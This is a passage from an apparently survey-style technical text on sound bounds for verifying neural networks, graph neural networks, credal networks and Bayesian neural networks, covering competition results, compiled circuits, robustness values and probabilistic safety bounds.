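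Soltanalian proves that exact verification remains hard even after a little random noise is added to the network's weights, so the hardness does not depend on weights that are exactly aligned. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming is extremely slow on some inputs, but adding noise to any input makes it fast on average. The theorem concerns networks whose weights and biases are at most 1 in absolute value before Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to each. No sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP with a small chance of error.

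The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The network's maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 3m/10 otherwise, so a threshold halfway between them is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, from either value. The noise can change the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the smallest formulas in the proof.

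The result applies even to networks with a single hidden layer and at most three inputs to each neuron. But an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition measures performance on more typical networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the July 2026 competition, which had grown to 13 tools. Its main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, and the networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.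 A tool scored ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a GPU, and uses mixed-integer programming for some small networks. It decided 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108. Its developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months.

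SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, uses bounds without branching. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if these all fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Branching therefore helped mainly with proofs. The comparison is not entirely even, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and entered 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN entered 24.

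The table shows three of the benchmarks. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that produce turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions, and the other two contain image classifiers.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proved, refuted | SuperSimple: proved, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139, 47 | 54, 38 |
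| CORA | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | about 30 s | 180 | 25, 127 | 21, 126 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127, 33 | 0, 33 |

On CORA, branching added only four proofs. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved nothing, but the benchmark's designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They filtered at least two other benchmarks similarly, so the overall results understate how often bounds alone would be enough in ordinary use.

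A tool called Agate combined plain IBP with splitting of the input ranges and proved 85 of the ACAS Xu instances, more than SuperSimple, which used tighter bounds but no splitting. Splitting inputs is practical for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five. The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. In another benchmark, some of the image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the winning tool decided 20 of 21 instances.

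The hardest benchmark in the published breakdown used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The winner decided 38 of 60 instances, with an average time limit of six minutes. The organisers chose many of these instances for their difficulty, based on tests in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It failed to decide 5% of the properties overall and 14% for one of the wider networks.

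### Bound tightening and exact solving for graph neural networks

Graph neural networks provide a direct test of how much an exact solver benefits from better bounds. Their input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, a node's new values depend on its own values and those of its neighbours. An attacker may add or remove a limited number of edges.

*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives every possible edge a binary variable that is 1 if the edge is present. A neighbour's contribution is then this variable multiplied by an unknown number, and linear constraints can again represent the product exactly. However, multiplying two unknowns makes the network's layers nonlinear, so methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly are difficult to apply.

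Hojny and colleagues compared three ways of computing the limits that the constraints need:

- The basic method lets any set of edges be present, so a node's lower limit includes every negative contribution in the graph.
- Static tightening starts from the original neighbours and makes only as many changes as the attacker's budget for that node allows, choosing the most harmful ones.
- Aggressive tightening repeats this calculation throughout the search, taking into account the edges that the solver has already fixed and the budget that remains.

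In their six-node example, the attacker can change three edges at one node. The basic limits for that node are [−9, 9], and static tightening narrows them to [−4, 9]. After the search has fixed four edges, aggressive tightening gives [−1, 4].

They tested these methods on two sets of molecular graphs, ENZYMES (33 nodes per graph on average) and MUTAG (18 nodes), using the open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver Gurobi. Each problem had a two-hour time limit.

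| Solver and limits | ENZYMES: solved of 5,915 | Mean time | MUTAG: solved of 1,589 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, basic | 5,579 | 606 s | 1,575 | 680 s |
| SCIP, static | 5,831 | 231 s | 1,589 | 196 s |
| SCIP, aggressive | 5,817 | 246 s | 1,589 | 208 s |
| Gurobi, basic | 5,892 | 86 s | 1,589 | 35 s |
| Gurobi, static | 5,895 | 75 s | 1,589 | 60 s |

Static tightening made SCIP about three times faster and let it solve 266 more problems. It slowed Gurobi on MUTAG, where only 44 of the 1,589 instances were robust. For the others, the solver only had to find one successful attack, and tight bounds do not help much with that. On the 44 robust instances, static tightening reduced Gurobi's mean time from 162 to 74 seconds.

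Tighter limits did not always make solving faster. Aggressive tightening was slightly slower than static tightening overall, although it was faster on the robust MUTAG instances, averaging 238 seconds compared with 336. Hojny and colleagues also computed limits by solving linear programs for each quantity. These limits were tighter than the static ones, but the solver took about as long with either.

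The table excludes instances on which the solvers gave contradictory results, about 1% of ENZYMES and 15% of MUTAG. At least one solver must have been wrong in each case, even though the method is sound in theory.

Liu and colleagues extended exact verification to networks that take the maximum or mean of the neighbours' values instead of the sum. Their tool, GNNev, encodes the network one layer at a time, starting with the last, and lets that layer's inputs take any values within their precomputed limits. This is a relaxation, so if the solver finds no violation, the network is robust and the search can stop. Otherwise, the tool adds the previous layer and tries again. The encoding is exact once it includes every layer.

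Starting from the last layer is especially useful for classifying a single node. The prediction depends on the node's neighbours, their neighbours and so on, so each earlier layer can bring in many more nodes. Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with the faster of Hojny and colleagues' two Gurobi versions, considering only edge removals and allowing 300 seconds per problem. They used two networks of scientific papers linked by citations. GNNev solved every problem within 40 seconds on one and 120 seconds on the other, including five that the earlier method could not finish. The results were closer for classifying whole graphs. On ENZYMES, GNNev was faster on 55% of the problems that could be solved.

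GNNev's counterexamples also showed that, in a network trained to detect fraudulent users on Amazon, changing only the length of the username, to anything from one to ten characters, could change the prediction for 29% of the users tested.

Liu and colleagues report that RobLight, an exact tool that uses bound propagation within its own branch-and-bound search, is faster than GNNev for changes to edges. RobLight cannot handle changes to the nodes' attributes, such as the length of a username, and does not produce a certificate that others can check.

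## Bounds computed on compiled circuits, from 2017

Bound propagation suits neural networks partly because their layers already define a short sequence of steps. A Bayesian network specifies only probability tables, and the sum that gives a marginal probability can have exponentially many terms. Compiling the network produces an arithmetic circuit that computes the same sum, often in far fewer steps. Bounds can then propagate up through the circuit much as they do through the layers of a neural network.

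### Compiling a Bayesian network

*A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2003) represents a network as a polynomial with one term for every complete outcome. Each term multiplies the table entries for that outcome by one indicator for each variable's value. To find the probability of an event, the user sets an indicator to 0 if the event excludes its value and to 1 otherwise, which leaves only the terms that agree with the event.

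Factoring can greatly shorten this polynomial. Suppose one yes-or-no variable is the only parent of ten others. The polynomial has 2^11 = 2,048 terms, but the ten children are independent once the parent's value is fixed. For each value of the parent, a circuit can therefore compute a two-term sum for each child and multiply the ten sums. It then adds the two results, for a total of 21 sums.

Compiling a network into a circuit takes more work than evaluating the circuit, but it is done only once. Each later query takes one pass through the circuit, in time proportional to its number of edges. In *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021) first encode the network as a logical formula. The program C2D then rewrites the formula so that every "or" joins mutually exclusive cases and every "and" joins parts with no variables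 in common. Replacing each "or" with an addition and each "and" with a multiplication gives the circuit. Compiling takes time and memory proportional to n · w · 2^w, where n is the number of variables in the formula and w is its treewidth, so both grow exponentially with treewidth.

### Credal sum-product networks

A sum-product network is a circuit in which each sum node takes an average of its branches, weighted by probabilities, and each product node multiplies parts that have no variables in common. In *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017) gave each sum node its own credal set, from which its weights can be chosen independently of the weights at other nodes.

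One of their examples is a mixture of three components with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Event A has probability 0.6 in the first two components, which share a node, and 0.1 in the third, so its overall probability is 0.45. In the credal version, up to 10% of any other distribution can contaminate the weights at each node. The probability of A then ranges from 0.54 to 0.64 in the first two components and from 0.09 to 0.19 in the third, whose own weight ranges from 0.27 to 0.37. The overall probability is highest when all three components are at their upper ends and the third has as little weight as possible:

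0.73 × 0.64 + 0.27 × 0.19 = 0.5185

The lowest value is 0.63 × 0.54 + 0.37 × 0.09 = 0.3735.

The algorithm computes both bounds exactly, each in a single pass from the leaves to the root. At every sum node, it solves a small linear program to choose the best weights for the values of the node's children. No value in the circuit is negative, so raising one node never lowers a node above it, and the best weights at each node don't depend on the rest of the circuit. This holds even when several nodes share a child, because raising the child lowers none of them.

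Conditional probabilities don't have this property. Minimizing P(x | e) requires making P(x, e) small compared with P(not x, e), and a shared node may contribute to both, so its best value is low in one place and high in the other. Mauá and colleagues prove that computing bounds on conditional expectations is NP-hard in general. For a function of one variable, it takes polynomial time if every internal node has at most one parent, which is true of the circuits that most learning algorithms produce.

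*Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams* (Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that remains sound when nodes are shared, meaning they have several parents. Its circuits assign probability zero to every outcome that breaks a given set of logical rules. To compute a conditional probability, the algorithm lets a shared node take different weights each time the calculation uses it. This relaxation makes the result an outer bound.

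In one example, a variable X₃ has the same probability θ of being true whether or not X₁ is true, so observing X₃ doesn't change the probability of X₁. If X₁ has probability 0.5 and θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the exact conditional probability of X₁ is 0.5. But the algorithm uses θ = 0.4 where X₁ is true and θ = 0.6 where it is false, so it returns a lower bound of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

The algorithm can also detect some cases where its bound is exact, with almost no extra computation. It records the weights it picks at each use of a shared node. If the weights match across all uses of every shared node, the relaxed solution is an allowed model and the bound is exact.

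### Decision rules in a changing environment

Wang and colleagues use circuits to bound how badly a classifier could perform after the process that generates its data changes. They add the classifier to the Bayesian network as an extra variable, with the input features as its parents, and compile the two together. The probability of a false negative is then a marginal probability.

The method lets the probability tables of some chosen variables change in any way and treats the rest as exact. The maximum occurs at a corner of the credal set, and every corner of an unrestricted credal set puts all the probability on one value. The algorithm therefore sets the changeable parameters to 1 and, at each node that splits on a changeable variable, takes the maximum over the branches instead of their sum. It adds and multiplies as usual at all other nodes.

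The circuit must split on a variable's parents before it splits on the variable. Otherwise, one choice of branch would have to serve several rows of the table, although a real change could affect each row differently, and the result might be too low. This rule makes the circuits larger:

| Network | Order | Treewidth of formula | Circuit size (edges) | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | free | 24 | 167,121 | 0.5 s |
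| insurance | parents first | 31 | 794,267 | 4 s |
| win95pts | free | 51 | 1,210,072 | 3 s |
| win95pts | parents first | 58 | 52,266,950 | 77 s |
| hepar2 | free | 53 | 8,096,874 | 49 s |
| hepar2 | parents first | 51 | 123,108,407 | 73 s |

The increase ranges from about 5 times for the insurance network to 43 times for win95pts. Even so, 123 million edges is far less than 2^51 (about 2 × 10^15). A circuit with parents first also works for any choice of changeable variables, so the user can compile it once and use it for every scenario.

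The insurance network describes drivers, cars and claims. Wang and colleagues imagine a company that predicts whether a claim's medical cost will be high, using the driver's age, driving history and car model. A false negative is a costly claim that the classifier predicted would be cheap. Customers might try to get lower premiums by hiding accidents or choosing a different car, and they might also change the cushioning inside it. The method gives these upper bounds:

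| What customers can change | False negatives | All high-cost claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Car model | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| Car model and cushioning | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

When customers can change their driving history, the two columns agree, so the classifier might miss every high-cost claim. Wang and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the classifier, which always predicts a low cost when the driving history is "none". Worse cushioning makes expensive injuries more common, but cushioning isn't an input to the classifier.

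To see how loose the upper bounds were, Wang and colleagues also computed inner bounds with a local search that changes one table row at a time. Across eight tests on the three networks, the two bounds agreed to the published precision in four tests and differed by at most 0.016 in the other four. The largest difference came from an insurance scenario with six changeable variables and about 10^36 combinations of corners. Each run of either algorithm took at most a few seconds.

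### One table row at several nodes

Treating each table as either exact or completely unknown leaves out the most common case, in which data or experts have narrowed a probability to an interval. Wijk and colleagues extended the method to arbitrary credal sets by turning the arithmetic circuit into a credal sum-product network:

1. Compile the Bayesian network into a circuit that splits on parents before children.
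2. For each sum node, find the row of the table that applies there. The order in step 1 guarantees that there is only one, because the values of the parents are already fixed.
3. Move the entries of that row onto the node's branches as weights.
4. Give the node the credal set of that row, and let its weights vary independently of all other nodes.
5. Find the maximum with one upward pass.

The fourth step is a relaxation. The same row often applies at several nodes, and in the real model its entries must be the same at all of them. The relaxation gives each node its own copy of the row and lets the copies differ, so the result is an outer bound on the true maximum. This makes an intractable problem solvable in time proportional to the size of the circuit, apart from the small optimisation at each sum node.

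The disease example from earlier shows the effect. At most 10% of patients have the severe strain, whose carriers test positive half the time and show symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Patients receive treatment only if their symptoms and test result agree. Wijk and colleagues compile the variables in the order strain, test, symptoms, treatment. The circuit therefore has one symptom node under a positive test and another under a negative test. The first node takes the lowest symptom rate, which leaves 0.6 of its patients untreated, and the second takes the highest, which leaves 0.8 untreated. The bound is

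0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07

With a single symptom rate v for both groups, the probability is

0.1 × (0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

whatever the value of v, so 0.05 is the true maximum.

Compiling symptoms before test results gives this value. The circuit then has only one symptom node for the severe strain, with a test node under each branch. A patient with symptoms goes untreated after a negative test, and a patient without symptoms goes untreated after a positive test. Each of these results has probability 0.5, so the symptom node has the value 0.5v + 0.5(1 − v) = 0.5, and the bound is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The circuit still contains two copies of the severe strain's test probabilities, but the copies cannot differ because these probabilities are exact.

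### What the order of variables does to the bound

Wijk and colleagues describe the looseness precisely by proving that the circuit's bound equals the maximum probability in an enlarged network. This network has an arrow from each variable to every later one in the order used for compilation, so its tables have more rows. Each new row keeps the credal set of the old row it extends, but rows that differ only in the added parents may take different values.

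The proof unfolds the circuit into a tree that fixes one variable at a time in the chosen order. Each node corresponds to one combination of values for all earlier variables, and the added arrows let a table depend on exactly those values. Unfolding can turn one shared node into several, but the values on their branches are proportional, so the same weights are best for all of them and the maximum doesn't change.

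In the disease example, the first order adds an arrow from test to symptoms, which lets the symptom rate depend on the test result. The second order adds an arrow from symptoms to test, which has no effect because the test probabilities are exact. This suggests placing uncertain variables as early as the original arrows allow, although an order that tightens the bound may also enlarge the circuit.

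Sometimes no order gives exact bounds. The earlier warning light is an example. It comes on with probability 0.9 when two independent sensors agree and 0.1 when they disagree, and each sensor reads high with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Whichever sensor comes first, the second gains an arrow from it, so the second sensor's probability of reading high can be 0.6 when the first reads high and 0.4 when it reads low. The sensors then agree 60% of the time, and the upper bound is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. By symmetry, the lower bound is 0.42.

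| Method | Bounds for the warning light | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A/R (1992) | [0.356, 0.644] | 0.288 |
| Compiled circuit, either order | [0.420, 0.580] | 0.160 |
| Exact range | [0.484, 0.516] | 0.032 |

The circuit gives a narrower interval than A/R because it treats only the second sensor's probability as two separate numbers, and both must still lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The 2U and A/R+ algorithms are exact here, but their bounds are guaranteed only on polytrees. The circuit method is sound on any graph the compiler can handle.

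The relaxed solution can also give an inner bound. For each row of a table, the algorithm picks the weights from one of the row's copies and uses them at every node where that row applies, which produces an allowed model. Wijk and colleagues improve this model by local search, trying other copies and keeping any change that raises the probability. If the search reaches the upper bound, both bounds are exact.

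### Tests on CREPO and hepar2

Cabañas and Antonucci created CREPO as a common benchmark for credal network algorithms. It contains 378 randomly generated networks with at most ten variables, two or three values per variable, and two to six corners per credal set. They chose queries whose answers depend on as much of the network as possible.

Wijk and colleagues used 960 queries from CREPO. Exact variable elimination solved 768 of them and exceeded the 16 GB memory limit on the other 192. The table covers only the solved queries, including results for ApproxLP, the local search by linear programming that yields only inner bounds.

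| Method | Kind of bound | Mean difference from exact maximum | Mean compilation time | Mean time after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact variable elimination | exact | 0 | none | 626 ms |
| ApproxLP | inner | 0.0523 too low | none | 384 ms |
| Circuit with local search | inner | 0.0432 too low | 6 ms | 46 ms |
| Circuit, one order | outer | 0.0018 too high | 6 ms | 2 ms |
| Circuit, best of 30 orders | outer | 0.0015 too high | 618 ms | 209 ms |

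On average, the bound from a single order was less than 0.2 percentage points too high and took 8 ms to compute, including compilation. Trying 30 orders barely improved the bound and took longer than the exact method. Bounds on individual queries could be much looser than these averages, and every network in the benchmark is small.

The order mattered more on the 192 hard queries. The best of 30 orders gave bounds 0.022 lower on average than those from a single order, about 70 times the improvement on the solved queries. The true maxima are unknown for these queries, and ApproxLP's inner bounds were on average 0.053 below the best outer bounds, so the two bounds can't determine whether the maximum exceeds a threshold inside this gap. Only the circuit method gave any guarantee on these queries. Computing bounds with a single order took 2 ms after compilation, and ApproxLP took 1.15 seconds.

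Wijk and colleagues tested larger models using hepar2, which has 70 variables. They let every parameter vary by 0.1 and added a decision rule to the network. Exact elimination and ApproxLP both ran out of memory even without the rule. Compilation took 287 seconds, after which an upper bound took 4 seconds and a lower bound took 429 seconds. Over 100 random queries, the two bounds were 0.092 apart on average. Wang and colleagues had closed the gap on the same network, but let only a few chosen variables change. With uncertainty in every table, a user can get a sound bound on hepar2 quickly, but nobody knows how much of the 0.092 gap comes from the upper bound.

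The scores for ApproxLP are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Cabañas and Antonucci reported a root-mean-square error of 0.0058 for it on CREPO and a speed-up of 32 times over exact elimination. The later tests found a mean error of 0.0523 and a speed-up of about 1.6 times. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean error on the same queries, so the later tests must have used different queries, settings or software. This makes the comparison with ApproxLP uncertain, but it doesn't affect the circuit bound's own error of 0.0018, which Wijk and colleagues measured against exact answers.

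Cabañas and Antonucci also used the benchmark to test a faster version of variable elimination. Whenever a credal set has more than k corners, their method replaces the two closest corners with their midpoint, and repeats this until k remain. With k = 10, the method was 87 times faster than exact elimination and had a root-mean-square error of 0.0011. With k = 5, it was 147 times faster and the error was 0.0045. The midpoints lie inside the original credal sets, so these results are inner bounds.

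### Robustness of a single prediction

A bound on a classifier's error rate covers all the cases the classifier might meet, but a user may want to know whether one prediction, for one set of observed features, would stay the same if the model contained errors. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, measure this by the size δ of the smallest change to the model's probabilities that could change the prediction. They call δ the robustness value.

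A prediction ĉ for features f is robust if every allowed model p and every rival class c satisfy

p(ĉ, f) − p(c, f) > 0

Comparing joint probabilities is enough because both conditional probabilities have the same denominator, p(f). Increasing δ enlarges the set of allowed models, so the smallest difference cannot increase. A simple search over δ then finds where this difference reaches zero.

Mauá and colleagues proved that checking this condition is coNP-complete for credal sum-product networks in general. In a naive Bayes classifier, however, the features are independent given the class, so p(c, f) is the probability of the class multiplied by the probability of each observed feature given that class. The predicted class and its rival have separate feature tables, so the algorithm can set every feature probability to its lowest value for the predicted class and its highest for the rival.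 The two classes share only the class distribution, which the algorithm optimises last. The answer is exact for any number of features.

The plant's alarm can serve as a small naive Bayes classifier. Suppose 40% of faults are mechanical, and the alarm catches 90% of mechanical faults and 40% of electrical ones. When it goes off, the joint probabilities are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a mechanical fault and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for an electrical one, so the classifier predicts a mechanical fault. Now let every probability be wrong by up to δ. In the worst case, the difference is

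(0.4 − δ)(0.9 − δ) − (0.6 + δ)(0.4 + δ) = 0.12 − 2.3δ

This reaches zero at δ = 0.12 / 2.3, or about 0.052. The prediction cannot change if every probability is accurate to within five percentage points.

The calculation above limits the total variation distance, which is one of three kinds of change that Detavernier and De Bock consider. Each kind gives different limits for a probability q:

| Kind of change | Lowest value | Highest value |
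|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | (1 − δ)q | (1 − δ)q + δ |
| Total variation distance | max(0, q − δ) | min(1, q + δ) |
| Chi-squared divergence | max(0, q − √(δq(1 − q))) | min(1, q + √(δq(1 − q))) |

Earlier methods handled only the first kind. Robustness values from different rows cannot be compared directly, because δ measures something different in each row.

The other type of model, a generative forest, averages the probability distributions of many decision trees. Each tree is a circuit of two-branch sum nodes whose leaves contain simple distributions over the class and features. Detavernier and De Bock let the weights inside the trees vary but keep the leaf distributions and the equal weights of the trees fixed. For each rival class, they compute the difference p(ĉ, f) − p(c, f) at every leaf and pass it upwards, choosing the weights at each sum node that make the average as small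 as possible.

This procedure is exact for two reasons. First, every node inside a tree has only one parent, so the calculation uses each set of weights once. Second, there are no product nodes between the sums. The differences can be negative, and a product node could multiply by one of them and reverse which values are best, but a weighted average always falls when one of its terms falls.

Mauá and colleagues had already found that robustness can help identify errors. They trained sum-product networks on half of 700 images of handwritten digits and tested them on the other half, repeating this with different random splits. Median robustness was 0.036 for correct predictions and 0.003 for wrong ones. The gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best classes was nearly the same for both, with medians of 0.091 and 0.088. However, the networks were right 99.3% of the time, so the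 figures for wrong predictions come from few cases.

Detavernier and De Bock tested their method on 11 datasets of 323 to 3,000 records each, covering subjects such as credit, medicine and exam results. They discarded the least robust predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. The table compares total variation robustness in forests with two other ways of choosing which predictions to discard. One uses the model's own probability for the predicted class. The other retrains the model on ten random resamples of the data and measures how much the resulting models disagree.

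| Predictions discarded | Accuracy by robustness value | Accuracy by predicted probability | Accuracy by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| 25% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| 75% | 89.8% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 81.4% | 91.7% |

The forests were often wrong on the predictions to which they assigned the highest probabilities, and using robustness values avoided most of this problem without retraining. The differences were much smaller for naive Bayes classifiers. After discarding 75% of predictions, their accuracy was 91.6% with chi-squared robustness and 91.1% with predicted probability. Almost 10% of even the most robust tenth of the forests' predictions were wrong, because a robustness value proves only that nearby models make the same prediction, which can still be wrong.

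## Networks with random weights or random inputs, from 2020

The neural network verifiers described so far check that a fixed network gives an acceptable output for every allowed input. If the weights or inputs are random, rare failures may be acceptable, and the verifier has to bound their probability. Since 2020, researchers have done this with the same interval and linear bounds and, for random inputs, with branch-and-bound.

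### Two kinds of robustness for Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. (It is not a Bayesian network in the sense used earlier.) Training uses the data to update a prior distribution over the weights to a posterior distribution. Drawing a value for every weight from the posterior gives an ordinary network, and the model's prediction is the average output of all such networks.

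Computing the exact posterior is intractable. The usual approximations are an independent Gaussian for each weight or a finite set of sampled networks. Any guarantee then holds only for the approximation.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, distinguish two properties. Let T be the set of allowed inputs, such as all images within a distance ε of an original, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn network gives an acceptable output for every allowed input:

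P_safe = P(f_w(x) is in S for every x in T)

where f_w is the network with weights w, and the probability is over w. Decision robustness holds if the decision based on the average output is acceptable for every x in T.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks that choose between two classes. Each gives the correct class probability 0.9 on every allowed image except one, where it gives 0.2, and that image is different for each network. No network is right everywhere, so P_safe is 0. But the average on any image is at least (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.67, so the decision is always correct. Now suppose 60% of the networks always give the correct class 0.51 and the rest always give it 0. Then P_safe is 0.6, but the average is about 0.31 and the decision is always wrong.

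### Adding up boxes of safe weights

Call a set of weights safe if its network gives an acceptable output for every allowed input. P_safe is the posterior probability of the region that contains all safe weights. Nobody can describe this region exactly for a realistic network, because even checking one point in it means verifying an ordinary network, which is NP-hard. But the probability of any part of the region is a lower bound on P_safe. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, find such parts as follows:

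1. Draw weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around them by letting each weight vary in both directions, by a margin proportional to the spread of its distribution.
3. Propagate bounds through the network, with the input anywhere in T and the weights anywhere in the box.
4. Keep the box if the output bounds lie entirely inside S.
5. Repeat many times, remove any overlaps between the boxes, and add up their posterior probabilities.

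In step 3, each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain neuron values. IBP multiplies their intervals using interval arithmetic. The tighter linear version bounds each product with the same kind of inequalities used in the multilinear programs for credal networks. Step 5 is easy for independent Gaussian weights because the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides.

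The result is a sound lower bound on P_safe, even though the algorithm randomly chooses which boxes to test. Bound propagation proves that every network in a kept box is safe, and since the boxes don't overlap, their total probability cannot exceed that of the whole safe region. An unlucky sample can only loosen the bound. Earlier statistical methods estimated P_safe directly from sampled networks, so their bounds held only with a chosen probability 1 − δ.

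Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network of two weights, w₁ and w₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Its output for the input 1 is

ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁))

and must be at most 1. The output exceeds 1 only if both weights are positive and their product is above 1, so P_safe is about 0.948. Suppose every box extends by 1 on each side of the sampled weights. If the first sample is (0, 0), both weights lie in [−1, 1] and the output cannot exceed 1. This box is safe and has probability 0.683 × 0.683 = 0.466. If the second sample is (−2, 0), w₁ lies in [−3, −1] and the output is always 0, so this box is safe too. It adds 0.107, which raises the lower bound to 0.573.

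Wicker and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2020 on a network that advises pilots whether to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It had four inputs and 512 hidden neurons. Checking each of four properties took 26 to 136 seconds with IBP and about five times as long with linear bounds. Linear bounds gave slightly higher results on two properties. All the reported lower bounds were above 0.97.

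Batten and colleagues later found that the published code overestimated these probabilities, so the numbers published with the algorithm were not valid bounds. The algorithm is sound, but the code combined the intervals for each weight across all boxes and multiplied the resulting probabilities, instead of computing each box's probability and adding the results. It therefore counted combinations of weights that no box contained. In the two-weight example, the box with w₁ in [1.1, 3.1] and w₂ in [−2.1, −0.1] is safe, since w₂ is negative. Swapping the two intervals gives another safe box. Together the boxes have probability 0.119, but the code's method gives 0.333, because it also counts the case where both weights lie in [1.1, 3.1] and the output is always too large.

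### Upper bounds and averaged decisions

The 2023 work by Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds on P_safe. If every network in a weight box is unsafe, P_safe is at most 1 minus the box's probability. To check a box, the algorithm attacks the sampled network to find an allowed input that the network gets wrong, then propagates the whole box with the input fixed at that value. If the output bounds lie entirely outside S, every network in the box fails on this input, which is enough to show that they are all unsafe. In the two-weight example, the output is at least 1.21 when both weights lie in [1.1, 3.1]. This box has probability 0.018, so P_safe is at most 0.982.

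For decision robustness, the algorithm can use any box, whether safe, unsafe or neither. In each box, bound propagation gives a lower limit on the probability of the correct class, over all allowed inputs and all weights in the box. The algorithm averages these limits, weighted by the boxes' probabilities, and assumes a value of 0 for all weights outside the boxes. If the boxes cover 90% of the posterior and the limit is 0.8 in each, the average output for the correct class is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The upper bound works the same way but assumes a value of 1 outside the boxes.

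These bounds may not converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, for two reasons. Bound propagation can fail to verify a safe box. The decision bounds also allow a different worst-case input for each box, whereas the real model averages its networks on a single input.

Wicker and colleagues applied the method to 40 networks that advise aircraft on horizontal turns, and divided the input space into 1.8 million cells. They report that P_safe is above 0.98 in 74% of the cells and below 0.05 in 21%, with about 6% undecided. Computing the bounds took 61 hours on a parallel machine.

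The procedure they describe cannot produce these probabilities. They used five boxes per bound, each extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the sampled weights. For one weight, such an interval contains at most 98.76% of the distribution, so a box over 1,000 independent weights has a probability of at most 0.9876^1000, or about 0.0004%. These networks had about 5,000 parameters, so five boxes cannot add up to 98%. The same problem affects their certificates for Gaussian posteriors on handwritten digits and traffic signs, for which they used larger networks and no more than five boxes. The error in the 2020 code would inflate results in this way, but Batten and colleagues describe it only in that earlier code.

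### Enlarging the boxes

Batten and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to explain why boxes of a fixed size work poorly. With 1,000 weights, even a box centred on the mean and extending three standard deviations in every direction contains less than 8% of the posterior. Covering most of the posterior with such boxes would take exponentially many, so the boxes have to be larger. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 101,770 weights and biases, so a box needs to extend about 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to contain half the posterior. But a box that is too large for the image being checked fails the safety check and contributes nothing.

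Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small version of each box and extends every side by the same margin until the box fails the check. It keeps the last box that passed. In the two-weight example, the box around (−2, 0) can double in width, because w₁ then lies in [−4, 0] and the output is still 0. The next enlargement fails because w₁ could be as high as 1 and w₂ as high as 3. The box around (0, 0) cannot grow. After allowing for the overlap, the two boxes have a total probability of 0.710, up from 0.573.

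The second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), extends some sides further than others. It computes how the safety margin changes as each weight changes. If increasing a weight raises the margin, the box extends further in that direction. If the weight has no effect, as when it feeds an inactive neuron, the box extends further in both directions. The gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so it can lead to a poor choice of box, but the bound stays sound because every box still has to pass the check.

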